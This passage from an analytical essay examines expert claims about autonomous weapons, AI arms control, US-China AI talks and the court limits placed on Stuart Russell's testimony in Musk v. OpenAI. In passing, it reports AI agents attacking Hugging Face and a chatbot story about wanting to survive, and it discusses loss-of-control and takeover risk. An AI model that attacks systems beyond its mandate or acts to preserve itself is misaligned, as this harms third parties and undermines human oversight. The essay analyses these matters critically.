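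Russell's evidence that autonomous weapons already exist is a little weaker than he makes it sound. He cites a UN report when he writes that Turkish Kargu-2 drones "autonomously" hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. The UN investigators wrote that remotely piloted aircraft "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had attacked the fighters. They didn't establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen a target by itself or killed anybody.

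By November 2026 there was more evidence. Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, relays activists' view that drones have struck targets independently in a few cases but that there has been no widespread rollout. Even this is hard to check, because public information often doesn't show how far a person was involved in an attack, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. Still, the ambassador's forecast was far too slow. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a weapon with all the features shown in the film, a tiny, mass-produced drone that hunts in a swarm for particular faces.

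Scharre was too sceptical about mass production. Ukrainian officials say their country produced about two million drones in 2024, most of them small. But armies bought them to fight other armies, and human operators fly most of them.

Russell also imagines a shipping container holding a million drones. A 40-foot container has a volume of about 67 cubic metres, which leaves 67 cubic centimetres for each drone, roughly the size of a tin of shoe polish. That matches the drone he describes, but a million of them would fill the container completely, leaving no room for launch equipment. Autonomy would remove the need for a million pilots, but people would still have to buy, arm, hide and move the drones.

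### Countermeasures

Scharre wrote that something as simple as chicken wire could defeat the drones in the film. Russell told Crowder that he knew of no effective defence, though he admitted he knew nothing about classified work.

The war in Ukraine offers each of them some support. Both armies hang nets over roads and jam the radio links between drones and pilots. Both have responded with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming doesn't affect, and drones that steer themselves over the last stretch. The defences save lives, but small drones still cause a large share of the casualties, and a city can't protect all its residents with nets. In the Kherson region, Russian pilots have chased individual civilians with small drones. A UN commission of inquiry reported in 2025 that these attacks had killed almost 150 people and concluded that they were crimes against humanity.

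Russell thinks an attacker can make up for unreliable drones by sending more of them, such as three instead of one. If each has an 80% chance of success and they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. But if they all fail for the same reason, such as fog or a net, three are no better than one, and a good defence tends to make drones fail together.

Russell and his colleagues cite the Blitz, the German bombing of Britain in 1940 and 1941, as evidence that defences develop slowly. They say that after nine months British countermeasures were at most 1.5% effective, lower than at the start. But as military historians know, radar-equipped night fighters shot down many more bombers in the spring of 1941 than over the winter. The V-1 flying bomb, a fairly cheap pilotless weapon, is a closer parallel. Germany began launching V-1s at London in June 1944, and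 on one day late in August only about four of nearly a hundred got through. However, V-1s flew straight and came from a known direction, whereas a swarm of autonomous weapons could take off from a lorry in the next street. Neither comparison settles much, and computer scientists are not the right people to choose between them.

### Spread to non-state groups

Russell and his colleagues estimated that the Islamic State's 2015 budget, about $2 billion, was probably enough to buy millions of lethal micro-drones on a black market. At $500 each, a typical price for a simple attack drone in Ukraine, the group could have bought four million, but only by spending its entire budget on them.

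Scharre agreed that nobody could keep crude autonomous weapons from terrorists, since anyone can buy the parts. He doubted that terrorists could organise a massive attack with them, and so far he has been right. Armed groups do kill many people with drones. In September 2025, a drone strike on a mosque in El Fasher killed more than 70 people, and local groups blamed Sudan's Rapid Support Forces. But no report has emerged of an armed group releasing thousands of autonomous drones at once.

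A government carried out the real attack that most resembles the secret one in the film. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 drones into Russia, hidden in wooden cabins on lorries, and attacked bombers at several air bases. According to President Volodymyr Zelensky, each drone had its own pilot and the operation took more than 18 months to prepare. Guards and fences around the bases didn't help much, which supports Russell, but the amount of preparation needed supports Scharre.

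Russell had told Crowder that someone with a few dozen drones "may as well have human pilots", and that autonomy becomes necessary only for tens of thousands. His remark was a much better forecast of the following nine years than the film was. It also makes the film's student murders a poor illustration of his argument, because a group could carry out many of them with piloted drones, which a ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't cover.

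### Whether a treaty would help

Scharre thought a ban wouldn't stop terrorists from building crude weapons and might not cover the drones in the film, since they pick their victims quite precisely. Russell answers that a treaty works by preventing mass production. Chemical weapons are easy to make, but under the Chemical Weapons Convention companies must check large customers, and nobody makes the weapons in bulk. By 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that member states had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

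It is a good precedent for keeping large quantities off the market. But drones are harder to control because armies already want them and ordinary factories make the parts. The same drone may be legal or illegal depending on whether its software waits for a person to approve the shot.

Russell also cites biological weapons, which President Nixon renounced in 1969 after scientists warned that they could become cheap weapons of mass extermination. The Soviet Union signed the treaty that followed, but then secretly built a huge biological weapons programme. Russell told Crowder that the treaty's lack of verification was a big weakness. Nixon was also giving up weapons that his generals had little use for, whereas generals now consider drones useful.

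The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) reports that a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument in September 2026. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom. Ukraine, which depends on drones as much as any country, supported or was at least open to a protocol, the Ukrainian news site LB.ua reports.

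The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The compromise isn't a treaty, but it goes further than the 2021 conference, which agreed to keep talking with no concrete goal, according to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021).

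In December 2017 Russell put the odds of a ban on autonomous weapons within a decade at "less than 50/50" and thought something weaker was possible, perhaps resembling the Pentagon's own policy. Events have so far matched his forecast. In 2023 the United States launched a non-binding declaration on military AI, which more than 50 countries have endorsed, though not Russia or China. Russell was less perceptive about how to persuade governments, and he himself calls his 2015 attempt naive. He told diplomats that year that cheap weapons of mass destruction would be against their own interests, which made him popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela but not with the Americans and British.

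It's hard to call Russell a trespasser on treaties, at least. He spent more than a decade working on ways to verify the nuclear test ban, and in late 2019 he joined a small group of supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, including military and diplomatic specialists, to look for a compromise. They considered a minimum weapon size, which would rule out swarms of tiny drones but let the great powers keep autonomous submarines and aircraft. The idea looks worse now because small drones have become some of an army's most useful weapons.

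Russell now looks to the UN General Assembly, where one country can't block a vote and where 163 states backed negotiations in October 2026. His precedent is the nuclear test-ban treaty, which the Assembly adopted in 1996 after a body that requires consensus had failed to. The treaty has never entered into force, because the United States and several other countries whose approval it requires haven't ratified it. Even so, only North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in the quarter-century after 1998, so a treaty can influence governments without binding them. But fear can lead countries to leave a treaty, as five European countries that border Russia recently did with the ban on landmines, another of Russell's models.

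### Hinton's comparison with nuclear war

At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Hinton predicted that countries would not cooperate on cyberattacks, autonomous weapons or fake videos, because they use these against one another. The result in Geneva fits his prediction. He did expect rivals to work together to prevent an AI takeover, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to prevent nuclear war, because no government wants to lose power to machines. He suggested that national institutes share methods of making AI benevolent. He thinks they could do this without revealing how to make it more intelligent.

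It is true that no government wants an AI takeover. But a government must also believe that its own AI could take over. Suppose two rivals agree to hold back, and each values the result at 0.5. If one secretly races ahead and keeps control of its AI, it gains 1. If it loses control, with probability *q*, it loses 4. (All these numbers are invented.) Cheating then has an expected value of

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 4 = 1 − 5q,

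which is more than 0.5 whenever *q* is below 10%. A president who believes Hinton's 10% to 20% has no reason to cheat. One who believes LeCun's "below 1%" has an excellent reason, and each side has to wonder which scientist the other is listening to.

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both knew what a hydrogen bomb would do, but they still took a long time to cooperate. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and the two sides set up a hotline and banned tests in the atmosphere only in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis badly frightened them. They kept building weapons, and the world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s. If AI follows the same path, treaties will come only after a close call, and the arms race will continue alongside them.

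Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), find that states give up weapons more readily when the weapons are horrible but of limited military use, the rule is clear, compliance can be verified and few countries need to agree. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) explain why arms control agreements are rare even among states that would benefit. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side learns where to attack. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) add that this is especially hard when a technology's civilian and military uses look alike from outside.

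| Condition | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, 1963 | Autonomous weapons | Training of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few countries need to agree | Yes, three at first | No, over a dozen are developing them | Perhaps two for now |
| Outsiders can detect a breach | Yes, from fallout | Rarely, since the difference may be in software | Partly, since a data centre is visible but its work isn't |
| Civilian and military versions differ | Mostly | No | No |
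| Governments agree about the danger | Largely | No | No |

Hinton's proposal to share safety methods also has a nuclear precedent. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has studied when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with its rivals. He found that explaining the general idea could be enough for a simple device, but that complex technology required specialists from both countries to work closely together, which risked exposing secrets. Hinton's field does cover the question of whether methods for making AI benevolent are separate from methods for making it clever. He may be wrong that they are, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions better usually also makes it more useful, including to an army.

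### Bengio on governance and LeCun on open models

In an essay for the *Journal of Democracy* in 2023, Bengio proposed that democracies fund a network of nonprofit laboratories to develop safe AI and defences against dangerous AI. He wanted several laboratories so that no single one could seize power. Political scientists would recognise a difficulty that Robert Jervis described in 1978. When other countries can't distinguish defence from preparation for attack, one country's efforts to make itself safer make the others less safe. The Chinese government may feel threatened by a powerful AI system even if a nonprofit runs it.

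Bengio seems aware of the problem. He has since argued that rivals won't trust each other's promises and will need technical ways to verify them, including chips that can report or limit how people use them. Computer scientists can sensibly contribute here, since engineers can test whether such a chip resists tampering, though they can't find out whether China's leaders would accept American inspectors in their data centres.

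LeCun expects control by a few governments or companies to fail because ideas spread. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, he wrote that the correct reading was that "open source models are surpassing proprietary ones", not that China was overtaking America. His reading had some merit, since DeepSeek had built on published research, including Meta's. But both readings can be true, and the model being free won't reassure a government that worries about China.

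Computer science alone cannot establish his wider claim that open models prevent any country from dominating. Some research on national power supports this claim. Ding argues that great powers have risen mainly by spreading a new technology through their whole economies, and less by inventing it first. Scharre similarly describes the rivalry over military AI as a race to adopt it rather than a spending race, since AI accounts for barely 1% of the Pentagon's budget. Countries can adopt a free model, but those with chips, electricity and trained staff will get far more from it.

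Rival armies can also use openly released models. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on an early version of Meta's Llama. Meta replied that one outdated model hardly mattered. Open release creates a more serious problem for treaties, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. Bengio's inspectors would therefore lose the chance to control each model whose release LeCun favours, though LeCun would answer that they were never going to control it.

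### The American and Chinese talks

Axios reported that after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". This gives Hinton's view some support, since the two main rivals have at least agreed to discuss the danger he thinks will bring them together.

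The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk. They announced no limit on AI training and no inspections. Their officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither step led to regular talks or a verified limit.

An incident channel can be useful without a treaty, as the 1963 hotline was, but only if the other side answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The caller also has to know what happened. OpenAI was slow to trace July's attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, and a government might take longer to learn that an attack on a foreign power grid came from a company in its own country.

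Suppose, again with invented numbers, that before the summit a specialist gave a 10% chance to binding, inspected limits on AI by 2030. Suppose also that governments on their way to such limits would announce talks like these 90% of the time, and governments that never get there would do so 45% of the time. The specialist's estimate should then rise to

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.45) ≈ 0.18.

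The second figure is the important one, because governments like to announce talks. Historians of diplomacy are much better placed than Hinton to estimate that figure. Allowing even one foreign inspector into a data centre would be far better evidence of a government's intentions than an announcement of talks, because a government that meant to cheat would be reluctant to let an inspector in.

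## The limits a court set on Russell's testimony

Diplomats and journalists have mostly let Russell choose what to talk about, but a federal judge limited what he could say when he testified for Elon Musk in Oakland, California, in May 2026. Before he testified, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the jury could hear most of his opinions about AI, but none about human extinction.

### Musk's case and Russell's part in it

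Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million, according to Lopatto and Robertson (2026). In 2024 he sued the company and two of its other founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, for turning a charity into a business. He later added Microsoft as a defendant, accusing it of helping them. Local News Matters reports that he could have won up to $134 billion. But on 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the claims, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. We can't tell from that verdict whether the jurors believed Russell.

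Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI had given up a mission of AI safety to make money. According to *Elon Musk's only AI expert witness at the OpenAI trial* (2026), a TechCrunch report republished by Powered by AI, the lawyers called Russell to give the jury some background and to establish that AI is dangerous enough to worry about. He was their only expert on the technology. They also had David Schizer, a law professor, to explain how nonprofits normally operate, and Paul Wazzan to calculate damages.

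A trial can therefore deal with a hybridized question by giving each part to a different witness. The judge also limited each witness to their assigned part. Microsoft worried that Schizer might comment on its dealings with OpenAI, which his written report didn't cover. Musk's lawyers conceded the point, and the judge barred Schizer from commenting on those dealings.

### The federal test for expert evidence

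Most witnesses in an American trial describe what they saw, heard or did. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert may also give opinions, but the side that calls the expert must first persuade the judge that four things are more likely than not:

1. The witness has enough knowledge, skill, experience, training or education in the subject.
2. The opinion will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact.
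3. The witness has sufficient facts or data.
4. The witness used a reliable method and applied it reliably to the case.

Judges interpret the rule in light of *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case. Two families had sued the maker of a morning-sickness drug, claiming it caused birth defects. The lower courts rejected the families' experts because other scientists didn't generally accept their methods. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance was only one factor. A judge should also ask whether the theory is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers, and what standards control its use. In 1999 the court held that judges must also screen experts who rely mainly on experience, but may decide which of these questions suit the case.

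Under a separate rule, Rule 403, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if its value is far outweighed by the danger that it will unfairly prejudice the jury, confuse it or waste its time. A judge can exclude an expert's opinion under this rule even if the expert is eminent and the method is sound.

Rule 702 resembles Ballantyne's principle in tying expertise to particular questions and requiring both evidence and skill. The main difference is that the court, rather than the expert who might be trespassing, decides whether the expert may testify.

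### Four opinions

OpenAI asked the judge to exclude Russell entirely. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* quotes the motion, which called him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "speculative" and "alarmist". The article also notes that Altman and Russell had both signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. That was embarrassing for OpenAI, but Altman's signature doesn't provide a method for estimating the risk. At a hearing on 13 March, OpenAI accepted Russell's academic credentials but argued that his opinions were personal views without enough science behind them.

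Russell had summarised his evidence as four opinions. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 25 March 2026), Gonzalez Rogers found him qualified to testify about AI's power, its risks and the incentives behind it, so her later exclusions don't imply that he lacked expertise.

| Russell's opinion | Ruling | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a powerful, transformative technology | Allowed | He is qualified, and it bears on Musk's case |
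| Without more progress in controlling AI, it carries substantial risks | Allowed | The same |
| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the risks | Allowed | His experience, and evidence of huge private investment |
| The risks could become catastrophic if people don't address them adequately | Excluded | Hearsay, and unfair prejudice under Rule 403 |

Of the three opinions the judge allowed, the third comes closest to trespassing, because incentives are a subject for economists and political scientists. OpenAI complained that it rested on Russell's "say-so" and an anonymous news article. The judge answered that Russell had long experience in the field, had worked on AI safety policy and had helped found an international association for safe AI. That experience is good evidence about what AI companies want but weaker evidence about governments, which the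 investment figures she mentioned don't cover.

Specialists in strategy have since given Russell some support. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) cites a December 2025 report by the policy research organisation RAND, which modelled the competition over AGI as a prisoner's dilemma. In this model, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The result depends on the payoffs RAND assumed, but it at least comes from people who study such problems.

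### Whose numbers were they?

The problem with Russell's fourth opinion was that he supported it with probabilities of extinction that he didn't adopt as his own, as Musk's lawyers confirmed. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that an expert can't be a mere "conduit" for hearsay, which is a statement that someone made outside the courtroom and that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Lawyers can't cross-examine the person who made it. An expert may use other people's findings, as a doctor uses laboratory results, but has to apply some judgment to them. She also ruled that unsupported probabilities of this kind were more likely to prejudice the jury than to help it.

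At the March hearing, OpenAI's lawyer had said that Russell himself put the risk at 1% to 3% a year for ten years. Over the decade, that comes to about 10% to 26% (1 − 0.99¹⁰ to 1 − 0.97¹⁰). This range is so close to the figures Hinton and others give that it may be their estimates converted to a yearly rate, though the lawyer's remark doesn't establish where it came from.

In pre-trial testimony on 2 December 2025, Russell was asked whether there was any scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction. He called it "the right question" and added that he couldn't say where other people's figures came from. He mentioned Acemoglu's figure of 25% and supposed that "this is his best guess given everything he understands about the technology". PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes the testimony at length.

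Russell's own argument didn't depend on a specific percentage. He thought people would accept a risk of about one in 100 million a year, and said nothing he had heard from the heads of AI companies or other experts gave reason to believe the risk was that low. Even 1% a year would be a million times higher. His argument is much like Price's about aviation, and it puts the burden on the companies to show that AI is safe enough. In court, however, Russell's side had to show that his opinion was reliable. An argument from the absence of evidence is therefore more useful to a legislature writing safety rules than to a party in a lawsuit.

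The judge didn't object to numbers merely because they were uncertain. In the same order, she allowed Wazzan to testify that Musk's contributions accounted for 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value. Wazzan had based this estimate on four factors, including Musk's share of the early funding and the stake the founders proposed for him in 2017, and had explained why each mattered. OpenAI accused him of choosing convenient factors, but the judge replied that this affected how much weight the testimony deserved, not whether the jury could hear it.

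Russell might have done better with his own estimate, built up from separate steps, as Carlsmith did for power-seeking AI. OpenAI could then have challenged each step. The judge might still have excluded the estimate as prejudicial or as a distraction, but not because Russell was only passing on somebody else's guess.

### The argument on 30 April

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, returned to the subject a few days before Russell testified. He had prepared a slide that mentioned the risk of a catastrophe without giving any odds. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that he understood the order to bar only numerical estimates. His reading had some basis, since the fourth opinion contains no number and the judge had found it prejudicial to the extent that it relied on unsupported probabilities. But she had granted OpenAI's motion against the whole opinion, and she now said that Russell couldn't discuss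 catastrophe or extinction at all.

The judge limited Russell's testimony because the case concerned a charitable trust. ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) quotes her telling the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that she thought a federal court might hold such a trial one day. When Molo insisted that we could all die because of AI, she said she believed that he believed it.

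NTD also quotes her as saying that Russell could testify to "the risks I've found credible". Her written order dealt only with unsourced probabilities and their effect on a jury. It did not examine and reject the risk of extinction, though the quote could give that impression.

Excluding the subject was reasonable for this trial, because whether AI could kill everyone has little bearing on what the founders promised one another, and jurors who are frightened for their families may punish a company for the wrong thing. The exclusion did make it harder for Musk to explain why a safety mission mattered so much, but he had already told the jury that AI could "kill everyone" while describing why he wanted OpenAI to be a charity. His statement was evidence of his motives whether or not the fear was justified, while the same statement from Russell would have been evidence that the danger is real.

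### What the jury heard

Russell testified on 4 May. Musk's lawyers first asked him about the benefits of AI. According to AIChief's *Stuart Russell is here to tell us about AI*, he mentioned medical technology, protein structure prediction, cheaper software and Waymo's driverless cars. He then discussed algorithmic discrimination and chatbots that reinforce delusions, such as a belief that Vladimir Putin is an alien.

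The judge limited Russell's testimony about jobs. *Individual vs. systemic risk* (2026), a live post from the courtroom, describes him saying that computer science students already had difficulty finding work and that he expected this to accelerate. OpenAI's lawyer objected that he was speculating, and the judge asked Musk's lawyer to move on. Musk's lawyer promptly asked about jobs again, and the judge sustained another objection. The post gives OpenAI's ground for objecting but not the judge's reason for agreeing, so it does not show that she found Russell unqualified to discuss employment.

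The objection was still fair. Russell teaches computer science students and can report how they are doing, and the Stanford payroll data on young software developers are consistent with his account. But his claim that the trend will accelerate is a forecast about employers. Calling it speculative challenges its basis rather than his profession, so an economist who made the same forecast without data could have met the same objection.

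OpenAI also had Russell's mention of Mythos, an Anthropic model, struck from the record as outside the scope of his testimony. He had given his pre-trial testimony before Anthropic announced the model. Lawyers need notice of what an expert will say so they can prepare to challenge it, but in a subject that changes every few months, requiring notice can leave a jury with old evidence.

Russell had more freedom to talk about the race to build AGI. ABC News quotes him as saying that "whichever company develops AGI first would have a very big advantage", and reports that he expected its lead to keep growing. He described a "winner take all" struggle and told the jury that pursuing AGI was in tension with safety. His field gives him good reason to think a very capable AI system could help its owner build a better one. Whether rivals could catch up by copying, spying or hiring away staff is a separate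 question, and LeCun thinks they could.

### The fee and the cross-examination

The jury learned what Musk was paying for Russell's time. ABC News gives his rate as $5,000 an hour, while AIChief's *We now have a very boring expert witness testifying to AI risks*, a republished post from The Verge, gives $4,000 an hour for the first 40 hours, or $160,000 in total, and $1,500 an hour after that. Schizer said he charged $1,500 an hour and had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 so far, according to The Mendocino Voice, so OpenAI hadn't singled Russell out.

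Russell's fee is a reason for caution, but it doesn't explain his opinions, which he had published years before Musk hired him. It may explain why the jury heard from him rather than another expert. Musk's lawyers could look for a distinguished scientist who already agreed with them, and nobody had to tell the jury how many others would have disagreed. Federal judges can appoint a neutral expert but rarely do.

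In cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers established that Russell had not evaluated the company's structure or its specific safety policies. His general account of the race could therefore be correct without showing that OpenAI had broken a promise. In an interview, the expert has to volunteer a limit like this, but here the opposing lawyers had good reason to bring it out in front of the jury.

Cross-examination can also strengthen a witness's evidence, and Russell's answers included a point that Musk's lawyers wanted the jury to hear. According to AI Law Wiki's *News-May-04-2026* (2026), Russell said under questioning that each company "individually feels it needs to be in this race" and that competition keeps them from stopping to fix safety problems.

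### Courts, parliaments and newspapers

In July 2023 Russell, Bengio and Dario Amodei testified together before a US Senate subcommittee about regulating AI. Senators at such hearings usually have a few minutes each to question witnesses and can ask about anything. No judge decides beforehand whether a witness has a reliable method, and a senator who hears an unsupported number may have no time left to ask where it came from.

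| | Federal court | Parliamentary committee | News interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | The judge, from the legal claims | The committee, broadly | The interviewer |
| Who challenges the expert | A lawyer who has read the expert's report | Politicians, in short turns | The interviewer, and perhaps other reporters later |
| Main strength | Ties each opinion to a question and a basis | Can consider future dangers and hear many fields | Reaches the public quickly |
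| Main weakness | Leaves out dangers that don't bear on the case | Can let guesses pass as findings | Seldom has time to examine the basis |

Parliaments shouldn't simply copy the court's limits. A court can leave extinction aside because it mostly decides what somebody did, but a parliament considering whether to restrict AI research can't. Musk's lawyers had 30 minutes for Russell's direct testimony, while a parliament can call a power engineer and an economist after the computer scientist and invite them all back when the technology changes.

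The judge's question about whose numbers these were would be useful outside court too. When the BBC asked Hinton about a 10% risk of extinction, viewers could not tell how much of his answer came from other people. Hinton also planned to take a warning from Christiano to European leaders. If he had tried to give that warning to a court, he would have been open to the same objection as Russell.

Publications sometimes test an expert's claims thoroughly, as *Quanta* did when it examined the transcripts behind Hinton's story of a chatbot that wanted to survive. But that article came out the year after his lecture, and many people who heard the story will never read the correction. In court, the people who hear a claim also hear the cross-examination, usually within the hour.

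Evidence that a judge admits can still be unreliable. American courts accepted bite-mark comparisons for decades, but in 2009 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences found that, apart from DNA analysis, no forensic method had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person with high certainty. Judges can miss a weak method when a whole profession vouches for it, and they would have similar difficulty with AI forecasters who all rely on one another's estimates.

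A parliamentary committee could adopt some of the court's procedure without limiting itself to as narrow a subject. It could ask each scientist to submit a short numbered list of opinions a week before the hearing, with the basis for each and any financial interest in the answer. One well-prepared questioner could then have half an hour, as staff lawyers occasionally do in congressional committees, and a specialist from another field could reply. Russell's four opinions would fit on half a page, and a committee could see at once that it needs an economist to assess the third.
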